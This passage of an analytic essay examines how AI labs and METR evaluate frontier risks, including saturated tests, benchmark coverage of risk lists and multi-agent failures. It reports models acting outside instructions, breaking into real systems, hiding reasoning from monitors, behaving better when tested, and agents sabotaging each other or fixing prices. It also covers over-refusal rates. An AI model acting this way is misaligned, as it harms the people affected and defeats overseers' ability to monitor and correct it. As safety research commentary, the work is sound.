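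Anthropic's cards also differ from one another. According to Mowshowitz's outline, the November card has sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and whether the model would publish harmful content to public package registries, the sites where programmers download shared code. The September card has no sections on these subjects or on "goal-guarding", acting to keep training from changing one's current goals. A new section can mean that a company has noticed a new risk, or just that it has reorganised old results.

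### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates a fairly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a set of problems from June to August 2026, according to noze. The newer problems may be harder, or the model may have seen something like the older ones in training. Either way, a better model could score higher only on the newer set.

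Saturation matters less when a company concludes that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and a perfect score on a hacking test fits that conclusion. But a company can't use a test on which every new model gets full marks to show that a model is still below a threshold.

By the time of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, its best task-based tests for automated AI research had saturated, and ai.rud.is found the report's rating of "low" noticeably less confident than before. For Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic drew on other evidence, including internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, the trend in its models' general capabilities, and a list of ways the model still falls short of human researchers. Each of these takes more judgement to interpret than a test score.

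In a May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised the use of a staff survey, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

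By November the dispute centred on that acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. If METR's estimate and the threshold measure the same thing, the central estimate is just below the threshold and the upper one is well above it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz thinks that decision was wrong.

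METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had by 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both findings can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. The cell has reached step 5, yet nobody can say with confidence which side of the threshold the models were on.

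To test for harmful manipulation, Anthropic measured whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign by itself. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for this risk, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

Both objections are reasonable. Simulated people may be much easier to persuade than real ones. But if a score in the threshold range doesn't count as reaching the threshold, it's hard to see what result on this test would count. The high score led only to a note about the test's limits, though a low one might have reassured Anthropic. Although the cell scores 4, manipulation still fits the definition of a measurement gap unless some other public test can change a decision. A trial with human volunteers, in which the score that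 would cause concern is set beforehand, would be more useful than repeating the simulation.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests of propensity assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in real use, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside its instructions in nine of 43 runs (21%) in the UK AISI hacking exercise of July 2026. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

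The two explanations predict the same scores but very different behaviour outside the test. A better-trained model should also be safer with real customers, but one that has only learned to spot tests could behave as badly as Mythos 5 once it believes nobody is checking.

To check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers can make the test more realistic and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. They can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being graded, or examine its internal workings for signs that it has recognised the test. Anthropic's September card includes both a review of training data for such remarks and analyses of the model's internals.

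Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is really doing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Mowshowitz also points to a disclosure in the August Risk Report that Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure. Under that pressure, a model can learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade, even if that reasoning doesn't reflect how it chose its action.

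A model that believes it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These incidents show that a model can do real damage when it wrongly believes its target is imaginary, but they don't show that it would knowingly attack a real company.

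Even Anthropic's own statements differ on how much weight to give such cases. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says that it attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to the US Congress, and later retreated from that position. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his complaints. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

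Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. A developer could partly answer this objection by keeping some tests entirely separate from training and publishing how it did so. The crosswalk can record whether the developer has done this, along with any check for test awareness.

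### Knowledge and real-world help

Weapons thresholds usually concern what people could do with a model's help, while many tests measure what the model knows or can work out. For example, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns replacing rare experts on novel weapons. Two of the automated tests Anthropic uses for it involve designing RNA sequences and predicting how well altered virus shells will package their genetic material. An expert might need those skills, but a model could excel at both and still fail to plan a project, notice a bad result or explain why an experiment went wrong.

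For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also ran an exercise with human participants that comes closer to the threshold. They had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes:

- 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, thought they couldn't have finished in the time without the model.
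- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

By the graders' estimate, the model made the work more than seven times as fast, since sixteen hours is two working days. The help looks much smaller given the feasibility scores, because a plan nobody could carry out isn't worth much, however quickly someone writes it. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered, which is a large part of what a rare expert contributes.

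Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but asks what result would have put it above. If Anthropic had said beforehand that, for example, an average feasibility score of 6 would cross the threshold, readers could see how far below it the model was. Without such a number, each new model can improve a little and each improvement can seem too small to matter.

The participants' opinions are also weaker evidence than an uplift trial, which compares people who use the model with people who attempt the same task without it. Amodei cites concerning results from biological uplift trials as one reason for the strength of Anthropic's safeguards. Even an uplift trial may assess only written plans, while making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

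How much help people get from a model also depends on its safeguards, which can fail even if the model doesn't change. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. As a result, the company retrospectively worsened its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is. Testing a safeguard before release can't reveal that it later stopped covering some of the traffic, so a company has to keep checking it while it is in use.

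### What METR found in the misalignment section

The August Risk Report's section on misalignment depends heavily on tests that a model might recognise. Anthropic builds its case from eight claims. The main ones run roughly as follows:

- The models probably have no strong hidden capabilities.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that shows up everywhere, but that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
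- Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm.
- If something does go wrong, safeguards will probably limit the damage.

The last of these is weaker for the worst case, in which a model is misaligned everywhere and nobody knows it. Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, so the argument relies on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

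Anthropic supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. A model that was misaligned everywhere and good at recognising tests could pass the alignment tests. Earlier models could have passed them in the same way, which would weaken the argument from experience. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

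In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

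If the risk is rated low because the models can't yet do enough damage, each more capable release weakens the case for that rating. The review concerns the situation in July 2026, and Anthropic has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2, both more capable than the models before them, so METR's agreement can't be assumed to apply to these versions.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. For the November review of automated research, METR had extensive non-public data as well as a private version of the report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended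 on the redacted information.

Anthropic has since widened METR's access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would let six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, isn't independent, and has only powers that Anthropic could take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

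These objections are strong reasons to doubt that METR could stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. They are weaker reasons to doubt METR's published findings, several of which were unwelcome to the company. Still, friendly reviewers may be slow to suspect certain problems. A cell at step 5 should therefore also state what the reviewer could see and whether the company could block publication.

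Preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer can turn up evidence before the reviewer reads them. In July, Anthropic searched its cyber tests and found three of the four break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of tests with internet access, which included the fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The company found no other incident as serious as those four.

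## Mapping public benchmarks onto the risk lists

Laboratories choose which of their own test results to publish, but anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it. So a risk may be measurable even when no laboratory reports a result for it, if a suitable benchmark exists. Several research groups have sorted public benchmarks by risk to find the risks that have none.

Researchers choose a set of benchmarks and a list of risks, then assign each benchmark, or each question in it, to the risks it tests. They count the assignments and look for risks with few or none.

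How well a risk appears to be covered depends on what is counted and which benchmarks are included. If one bias benchmark has 50,000 questions and one self-replication benchmark has 50 tasks, counting questions gives bias a thousand times as much coverage as self-replication, while counting benchmarks gives them equal coverage. A collection of academic exams will show almost no coverage of hacking, even if many hacking tests exist elsewhere.

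### Bench-2-CoP

Bench-2-CoP, a 2025 project named after the EU Code of Practice, sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that companies often report in system cards. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam test academic knowledge, CommonsenseQA and BBH test reasoning, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and BBQ tests for social bias.

The researchers used the Code's list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question with whichever of these 22 the question tested. The researchers then grouped the 22 under the EU's four risks using their own judgement, because the Code doesn't state which capability or propensity belongs to which risk.

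By their count, harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, CBRN 1.7%, cyber offence 0.8% and loss of control 0.4%. Three capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research. No question tested whether a model colludes with other AI systems or fails to coordinate with them.

Summaries of the project give different headline figures, partly because there are two ways to calculate them. Hallucination accounts for 53.7% of all the questions, but 61.6% if each of the six benchmarks counts equally. Equal weighting lowers the share for bias from 28.9% to 17.2%, because nearly all the bias questions come from BBQ. The shares for the EU's four risks use the raw question counts.

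### Recalculating the manipulation figure

The 88.2% for manipulation depends on which components the researchers chose to include. They added up five, the largest of which is hallucination. The table removes the four least direct components one at a time.

| What counts as testing manipulation | Questions | Share of 194,955 |
|---|---|---|
| All five components | 171,846 | 88% |
| Without hallucination (104,640) | 67,206 | 34% |
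| Also without bias (56,249) | 10,957 | 5.6% |
| Also without handling images, audio and other media (9,502) | 1,455 | 0.7% |
| Also without misalignment (813), leaving only manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 | 0.3% |

There are good reasons not to count hallucination questions as tests of manipulation. About 85% of them come from MMLU, where Bench-2-CoP counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. A model that gets a date wrong out of ignorance isn't trying to change anyone's beliefs. A skilled manipulator would probably know more than a clumsy one and make fewer such mistakes, so a good MMLU score is no reassurance about manipulation.

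The case for keeping bias is slightly better, since propaganda often uses stereotypes. But BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers a question, not whether it uses them to influence somebody. Most of the questions counted under other media describe a diagram or a picture in words, and the researchers call that count misleading.

The question counts for the other three risks shrink in the same way. Only 31 questions test offensive cyber capabilities and 17 test CBRN capabilities. The count for loss of control also falls to 31 without the misalignment questions, most of which test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. On this stricter count, all four risks have less than half a percent of the questions, so manipulation no longer appears well tested compared with the other three.

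The published totals also count some questions more than once. The model marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing hallucination and 1,852 as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, so at least 1,204 must have both labels. Counting a question more than once within the same risk would make that risk's published share too high.

The accuracy check gives little assurance about the rarest categories. Experts labelled 597 questions, and Gemini agreed with them well beyond chance, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement. But if only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN, a sample of 597 has roughly a one in twenty chance of including even one, so Gemini could have missed many CBRN questions without lowering its score. Even if it missed nine out of ten, the true total would be only 170, so the finding that these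 six benchmarks barely cover CBRN is fairly safe.

### Whether counting questions measures coverage

A benchmark's question count reflects how it was built more than how well it measures a risk. The 115,700 MMLU questions in Bench-2-CoP match MMLU's complete set of files, which includes 99,842 questions meant for training models. The exam on which companies report scores has 14,042 questions. Companies therefore appear to report no results on about half of the questions in Bench-2-CoP.

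Adding more questions of the same kind also improves the estimate of a model's failure rate less and less. A thousand questions are enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points. A hundred thousand narrow the margin to about 0.3 points, but provide no evidence about any other risk.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a testing system that covers all four of the EU's risks with 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, 0.6% of the number in Bench-2-CoP. One group of items covers loss of control. The researchers first linked each benchmark to specific harms and then linked those harms to the EU's risks, because a legal category is much broader than the behaviour a benchmark usually tests.

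The team selected benchmarks that it thought gave the clearest evidence. Its selection shows that public material on loss of control exists, but doesn't prove that the evidence is good. Bench-2-CoP's zeros apply to the six benchmarks it studied. They support its warning that companies can't demonstrate compliance with these benchmarks alone, but they don't show that nobody has built a test.

For each risk, a more useful count would include only the tests whose results could change a decision, because a hundred thousand exam questions might not do that even if one well-designed test could.

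### AIR-Bench and the 45 categories

An earlier study, *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), counted categories instead of questions. It compared three safety benchmarks with the 45 mid-level categories of AIR 2024, the merged list of risks from government and company policies. HarmBench covered 12 of them, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. SALAD-Bench had an advantage because it combines eight older benchmarks. Twenty-one of the categories appeared in at most one of the three benchmarks.

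The categories missing from all three benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues compared included automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, deterring people from taking part in democracy, sowing division, and discrimination against protected groups. Yet discrimination looks heavily tested in Bench-2-CoP, which found more than 50,000 questions on bias. Nearly all of them came from BBQ, which was not one of the three. The same risk can look neglected in one study and heavily tested in another because the researchers started with different benchmarks.

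Category counts also don't measure severity. HarmBench had the lowest coverage, but Zeng and colleagues noted its unique focus on catastrophic risks. A company worried about weapons might learn more from HarmBench than from a benchmark that covers twice as many categories.

Zeng and colleagues then wrote a benchmark to fill the gaps. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts spread over all 314 detailed AIR 2024 categories, about 18 each. They ran it on 22 models. When a prompt supplied a customer's finances and asked for a loan decision, most models gave one without warning against using it in real life. Automated decision-making, political persuasion and advice in regulated fields such as medicine were among the categories that models refused least often.

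So at least one of the empty categories hid behaviour that regulators care about, though it is less clear whether that behaviour is harmful. AIR-Bench gives full marks for refusing a request and generally none for helping, even if the help includes an ethical warning. But a bank's assistant that drafts a loan assessment for a clerk to check may be doing its job properly.

These gaps date from 2024, and AIR-Bench provides prompts for all of them. But benchmarks that covered all of AIR 2024 could still miss risks on the laboratories' lists, because AIR 2024 leaves out frontier safety frameworks.

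### How well the tested risks are understood

Researchers can also sort benchmarks by how much people already know about the risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by whether safety researchers are aware of a risk and whether anyone understands it.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 (81%) | A fixed list of prompts that provoke toxic replies |
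| Known but poorly understood | 33 (16%) | An automated search for new ways around safeguards |
| Understood in other fields but overlooked in safety testing | 5 (2%) | Failures on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 (1%) | Herd behaviour that emerges among several agents |

The study shows that most benchmarks repeat prepared questions about familiar problems, and few search for new ones. It can't show whether cyberattacks or manipulation lack benchmarks, because it doesn't group benchmarks by the danger they test. For example, a toxicity test and a fixed set of requests for help with a bomb would both belong in the first row. The last row was likely to be small, because nobody can write a fixed test for a danger that nobody has imagined.

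The percentages depend on how Yu and colleagues found their benchmarks. They searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" alongside terms such as "safety", "fairness", "bias", "privacy" and "adversarial", so they would have missed a test of exploit writing whose title and abstract used none of the search terms. They stopped collecting when new papers revealed no new patterns. This is a reasonable way to find the main kinds of practice but a weak basis for exact shares, and they describe their counts as indicative. Two of the researchers compared their labels on a pilot of ten benchmarks, and the team later cross-checked every assignment, but they report no agreement statistic.

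Their findings about scoring matter more for identifying measurement gaps. By their count, 79% of the benchmarks mainly report the share of answers that pass or fail, and 68% test single exchanges instead of longer conversations. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels. Most framework thresholds depend on severity, so a pass rate alone rarely shows whether a model has crossed one.

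Yu and colleagues propose combining failure rates with how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 95.1% of AIR-Bench prompts about hate and toxicity and 80.6% of those about sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.14% concerned hate or toxicity and 5.93% concerned sexual content. Multiplying the failure rates by these frequencies gives an estimated exposure of about 0.007% of all queries for hate and toxicity and 1.15% for sexual content. The failure rate for sexual content is thus about four times as high, but the estimated exposure is almost 170 times as high. These figures come from the paper's appendix because a table in the main text swaps the values for sexual and violent content.

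Weighting by frequency is useful for everyday harms, but it would mislead for catastrophic ones. Almost nobody asks for help with a pandemic weapon, so frequency alone would put that risk near the bottom. The estimate would also need a measure of severity, which most of these benchmarks lack.

### Benchmarks for agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) mapped 40 benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026 onto ten risks. The benchmarks cover AI systems that act, for example by running code or sending emails. A benchmark could count toward more than one risk, but only if testing each one was a stated aim.

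| Risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in unintended ways | 4 |
| Physical surroundings and wider ecosystems | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

Two of the six benchmarks on autonomy and control, both from 2025, fill cells that Bench-2-CoP found empty. RepliBench uses 86 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running. SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out hidden sabotage while a monitor watches it. All six benchmarks date from 2025 or 2026, so public testing of these risks is new.

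Risks that arise when several agents interact have nine benchmarks, more than any other kind of risk, but the benchmarks are similar. All of them run in sandboxes, isolated environments where the agents can use only a limited set of tools. Six don't measure whether the agents still do useful work, so a group of agents that refused every task could look perfectly safe. None tests how one agent's error spreads through a large system in real use.

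Memory has a similar problem. The six benchmarks devoted to it all test attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's records. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software shortens a long conversation to save space, which can happen without an attacker. An agent told to ask before deleting files could lose that instruction in the summary and delete files without asking.

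Li and colleagues argue that unrealistic tests make agents look safer. They compare OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools and found unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of vulnerable tasks, with ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools and the failure rate was 23.9%. The comparison is weak because ToolEmu's figure is for the safest agent it tested, while OpenAgentSafety's range covers several models on different tasks. Running the same models on the same tasks, with both real and imitated tools, would test the argument better.

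The mapping also rests largely on the judgement of the first author, who assigned the risks. Three language models then checked the entries for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1% of them, but Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates reliability, since the models saw the existing labels. A borderline benchmark could easily move between categories. The mapping shows zero for robustness, although seven benchmarks test it incidentally.

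### Whether benchmarks for the same risk agree

Adding a second benchmark to a cell does not make the cell easier to interpret if the two benchmarks rank models in opposite orders. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks and found almost no agreement among the rankings. Their measure of agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where four unrelated rankings would average 0.25.

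This result is less bad than it sounds, because the four benchmarks cover three different risks: harmful requests, prompt injection and pursuing goals in unintended ways. There is no reason to expect a model that refuses harmful requests to also be good at ignoring hidden instructions in a web page. For example, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest rate of unsafe behaviour on harmful requests and the lowest on AgentDojo, one of the two tests of prompt injection.

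The only comparison within a single risk is between AgentDojo and InjecAgent. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. Sampling error can't explain this gap. But ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so its scores are little use for ranking them. Its attacks may be too old or too easy for models from 2026.

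The AgentDojo scores need checking. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus a score called "security". If their software recorded a successful attack as a high "security" score, the results would be reversed, and the three models would have resisted every attack, in agreement with InjecAgent. Li and colleagues regard the vulnerability as genuine because the rankings were similar across most of AgentDojo's settings, but the rankings would be just as similar if every score were reversed. Reading a few transcripts would show whether the attacks succeeded.

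*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) provides better evidence. It examined 56 benchmarks and compared how those with the same label ranked models. Benchmarks labelled with the same capability agreed fairly consistently, but those labelled with the same safety concept did not. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations were often near zero or negative. An analysis of individual questions gave similar results.

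Even the rate of a single behaviour can depend heavily on the test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites research in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Some of that range may be legitimate, because one benchmark's requests can sound much more alarming than another's. But a company would give a very different impression of the model by reporting only the 13% than by reporting only the 58%.

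Low agreement between benchmarks doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. Two bias tests might cover different groups of people, in which case "bias" needs splitting into narrower risks. Five benchmarks in one cell should not count as confirming one another until someone has checked that they measure the same thing.

### Which gaps appear in several studies

| Possible gap | What the studies found | How far the gap depends on method |
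|---|---|---|
| Consistent behaviour when wording or conditions change | Li and colleagues found no dedicated agent benchmark, Bench-2-CoP found no systematic test among its six, and Yu and colleagues found few on unfamiliar data | Little; three different sets of benchmarks point the same way |
| Behaviour over long use | Yu and colleagues found that 68% of benchmarks use single exchanges, and Li and colleagues found none that tracks safety over extended use | Little |
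| Harmful manipulation | Bench-2-CoP has 642 direct questions, and Zeng and colleagues found related political categories missing | Moderately; the gap appears only after the recalculation |
| Loss of control | Bench-2-CoP found almost nothing, while Li and colleagues found six benchmarks | Heavily; newer tests exist, but all six use sandboxes |
| Several agents interacting | Bench-2-CoP found no questions, while Li and colleagues found nine benchmarks | Heavily; realistic tests are still missing |
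| Cyber offence and CBRN | Bench-2-CoP found 31 and 17 direct questions | Heavily; it included no specialised benchmark |
| Automated AI research | Bench-2-CoP found no questions | Heavily; the other studies did not look for it |
| Automated decision-making | Missing from the three benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues compared | Heavily; AIR-Bench now includes it |

The two best-supported gaps are in how researchers test models, and they affect nearly every risk on the laboratories' lists. A model might refuse a blunt request for help with a weapon but agree when the request is reworded, or refuse on the first day of a project and agree on the tenth. Another fixed set of questions about weapons would not reveal either problem.

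The mapping changes the apparent test coverage of manipulation more than that of any other specific risk. Bench-2-CoP's summary suggests that manipulation is the one systemic risk with plenty of tests, but the benchmarks mostly test something else. The agent study has no separate category for manipulation and puts disinformation under harmful requests. MAGPIE, one of the study's nine multi-agent benchmarks, records manipulation during negotiations, but between AI agents. AIR-Bench tests whether a model refuses to produce political persuasion, not whether its persuasion works on people.

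For cyber offence, the apparent gap comes mainly from the choice of benchmarks. ExploitGym alone has 28 times as many problems as there are cyber questions in Bench-2-CoP. CBRN is harder to judge, because the most informative tests may be too dangerous to publish. PropensityBench, one of the 40 agent benchmarks, covers biological and chemical dangers, but it measures what a model would choose to do with dangerous tools, while the laboratories' thresholds concern how much a model could help someone cause harm.

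Automated AI research shows how a risk can appear to have no benchmark coverage because of what each study included. Bench-2-CoP used general exams, AIR-Bench used categories from acceptable-use policies, and the agent study excluded benchmarks that measure only capability. None of them would have found MLE-bench, OpenAI's public 2024 benchmark for machine-learning engineering. The harder problem for this risk is that the tests have become too easy for current models.

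## Finding risks that no laboratory lists

A crosswalk of the laboratories' own lists reveals a missing risk only if at least one laboratory lists it. Google lists harmful manipulation, for example, so the crosswalk shows that some other companies do not. A risk that all eight companies left out would have no row, and adding a ninth company would help only if that company listed it.

The companies' risk lists are fairly likely to omit some of the same risks, because the companies borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing risks, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. A company that borrows another's method may also copy its omissions. Finding the missing risks requires lists by people who started from a different method.

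### Four outside sources

The broadest list is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected published lists of AI risks, extracted the individual risks and sorted them into seven domains. The first version, in 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents, and it has grown since. The repository contains only risks that someone has already written about, and a risk that many papers mention isn't necessarily a serious one.

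The International AI Safety Report 2026 is more selective. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the evidence on a small number of risks. They grouped these into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and human autonomy.

Besides the four risks that signatories must always assess, the EU Code's appendix covers five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These types exclude almost nothing, but they give a company little idea of where to look. The August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, gave concentration of power and economic security as examples. The November version kept the five types but dropped the examples, so a company starting from it would get no prompt to consider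 concentration of power.

Incident databases record harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database takes public submissions, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on news reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that such databases overrepresent events that attract attention and can't include events without precedent.

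The databases also miss incidents that nobody has noticed. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents that seem to have been coordinating with each other made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki. Nobody detected this until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). A search of the databases in July would have found no record of the edits.

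At least four risks have a category in the MIT repository but no category of their own in any framework in the main table.

| Risk | Category in the MIT repository | Nearest entry in a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among many interacting agents | "Multi-agent risks" | OpenAI's Undermining Safeguards, which includes collusion with the models that oversee a model |
| Concentration of power | "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" | OpenAI's aim that its approach to Critical models should withstand malicious insiders |
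| Harm to users' mental health, and emotional dependence | "Overreliance and unsafe use" | Google's harmful manipulation, but only if someone misuses the model |
| Slow loss of human influence over institutions | "Loss of human agency and autonomy" | Loss of control, but only if people can no longer direct a model |

All four depend heavily on how people deploy models: how many copies run, who commands them, how long users talk to them and which decisions they take over. Ziosi and colleagues found that many frameworks focus on a model's capabilities and tendencies and examine its surroundings less systematically. A laboratory that tests one model at a time could easily miss all four.

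### Failures among many interacting agents

A group of agents can behave badly even if each one behaves well alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

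No agent could meet both goals, so each had to choose between missing patients with sepsis and overspending. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per test patient, and the budget allowed treatment for only 14 patients.

Teams of agents using Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and at most about five for two other Claude models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for one agent is therefore weak evidence that a team will do well, even if the gap between them was small on another task.

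Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for the others. On the sepsis task, three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage: testing the finished system, noticing harm and trying to fix it. This figure is uncertain because a Claude model labelled the behaviours after seeing how each run ended. This could have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad runs, although it had to quote evidence.

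The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the teams directly. Giving one agent authority over safety and having the manager write a safety specification brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's range. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help.

Agents that work for different people have other problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, where researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget, teams running on Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the single agent. Many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

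Some remedies were simple. In a simulated clinic, three extra instructions, including one to book urgent patients for the same day, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. But the remedies differed from one setting to the next, and in an open marketplace there may be no one with the authority to impose them on strangers' agents.

These experiments show missed patients and wasted budgets, which are less serious than a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports more worrying behavior. Three agents each had to convert the same software into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They sabotaged one another, in some runs with self-replicating malware. When competing sellers had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost immediately.

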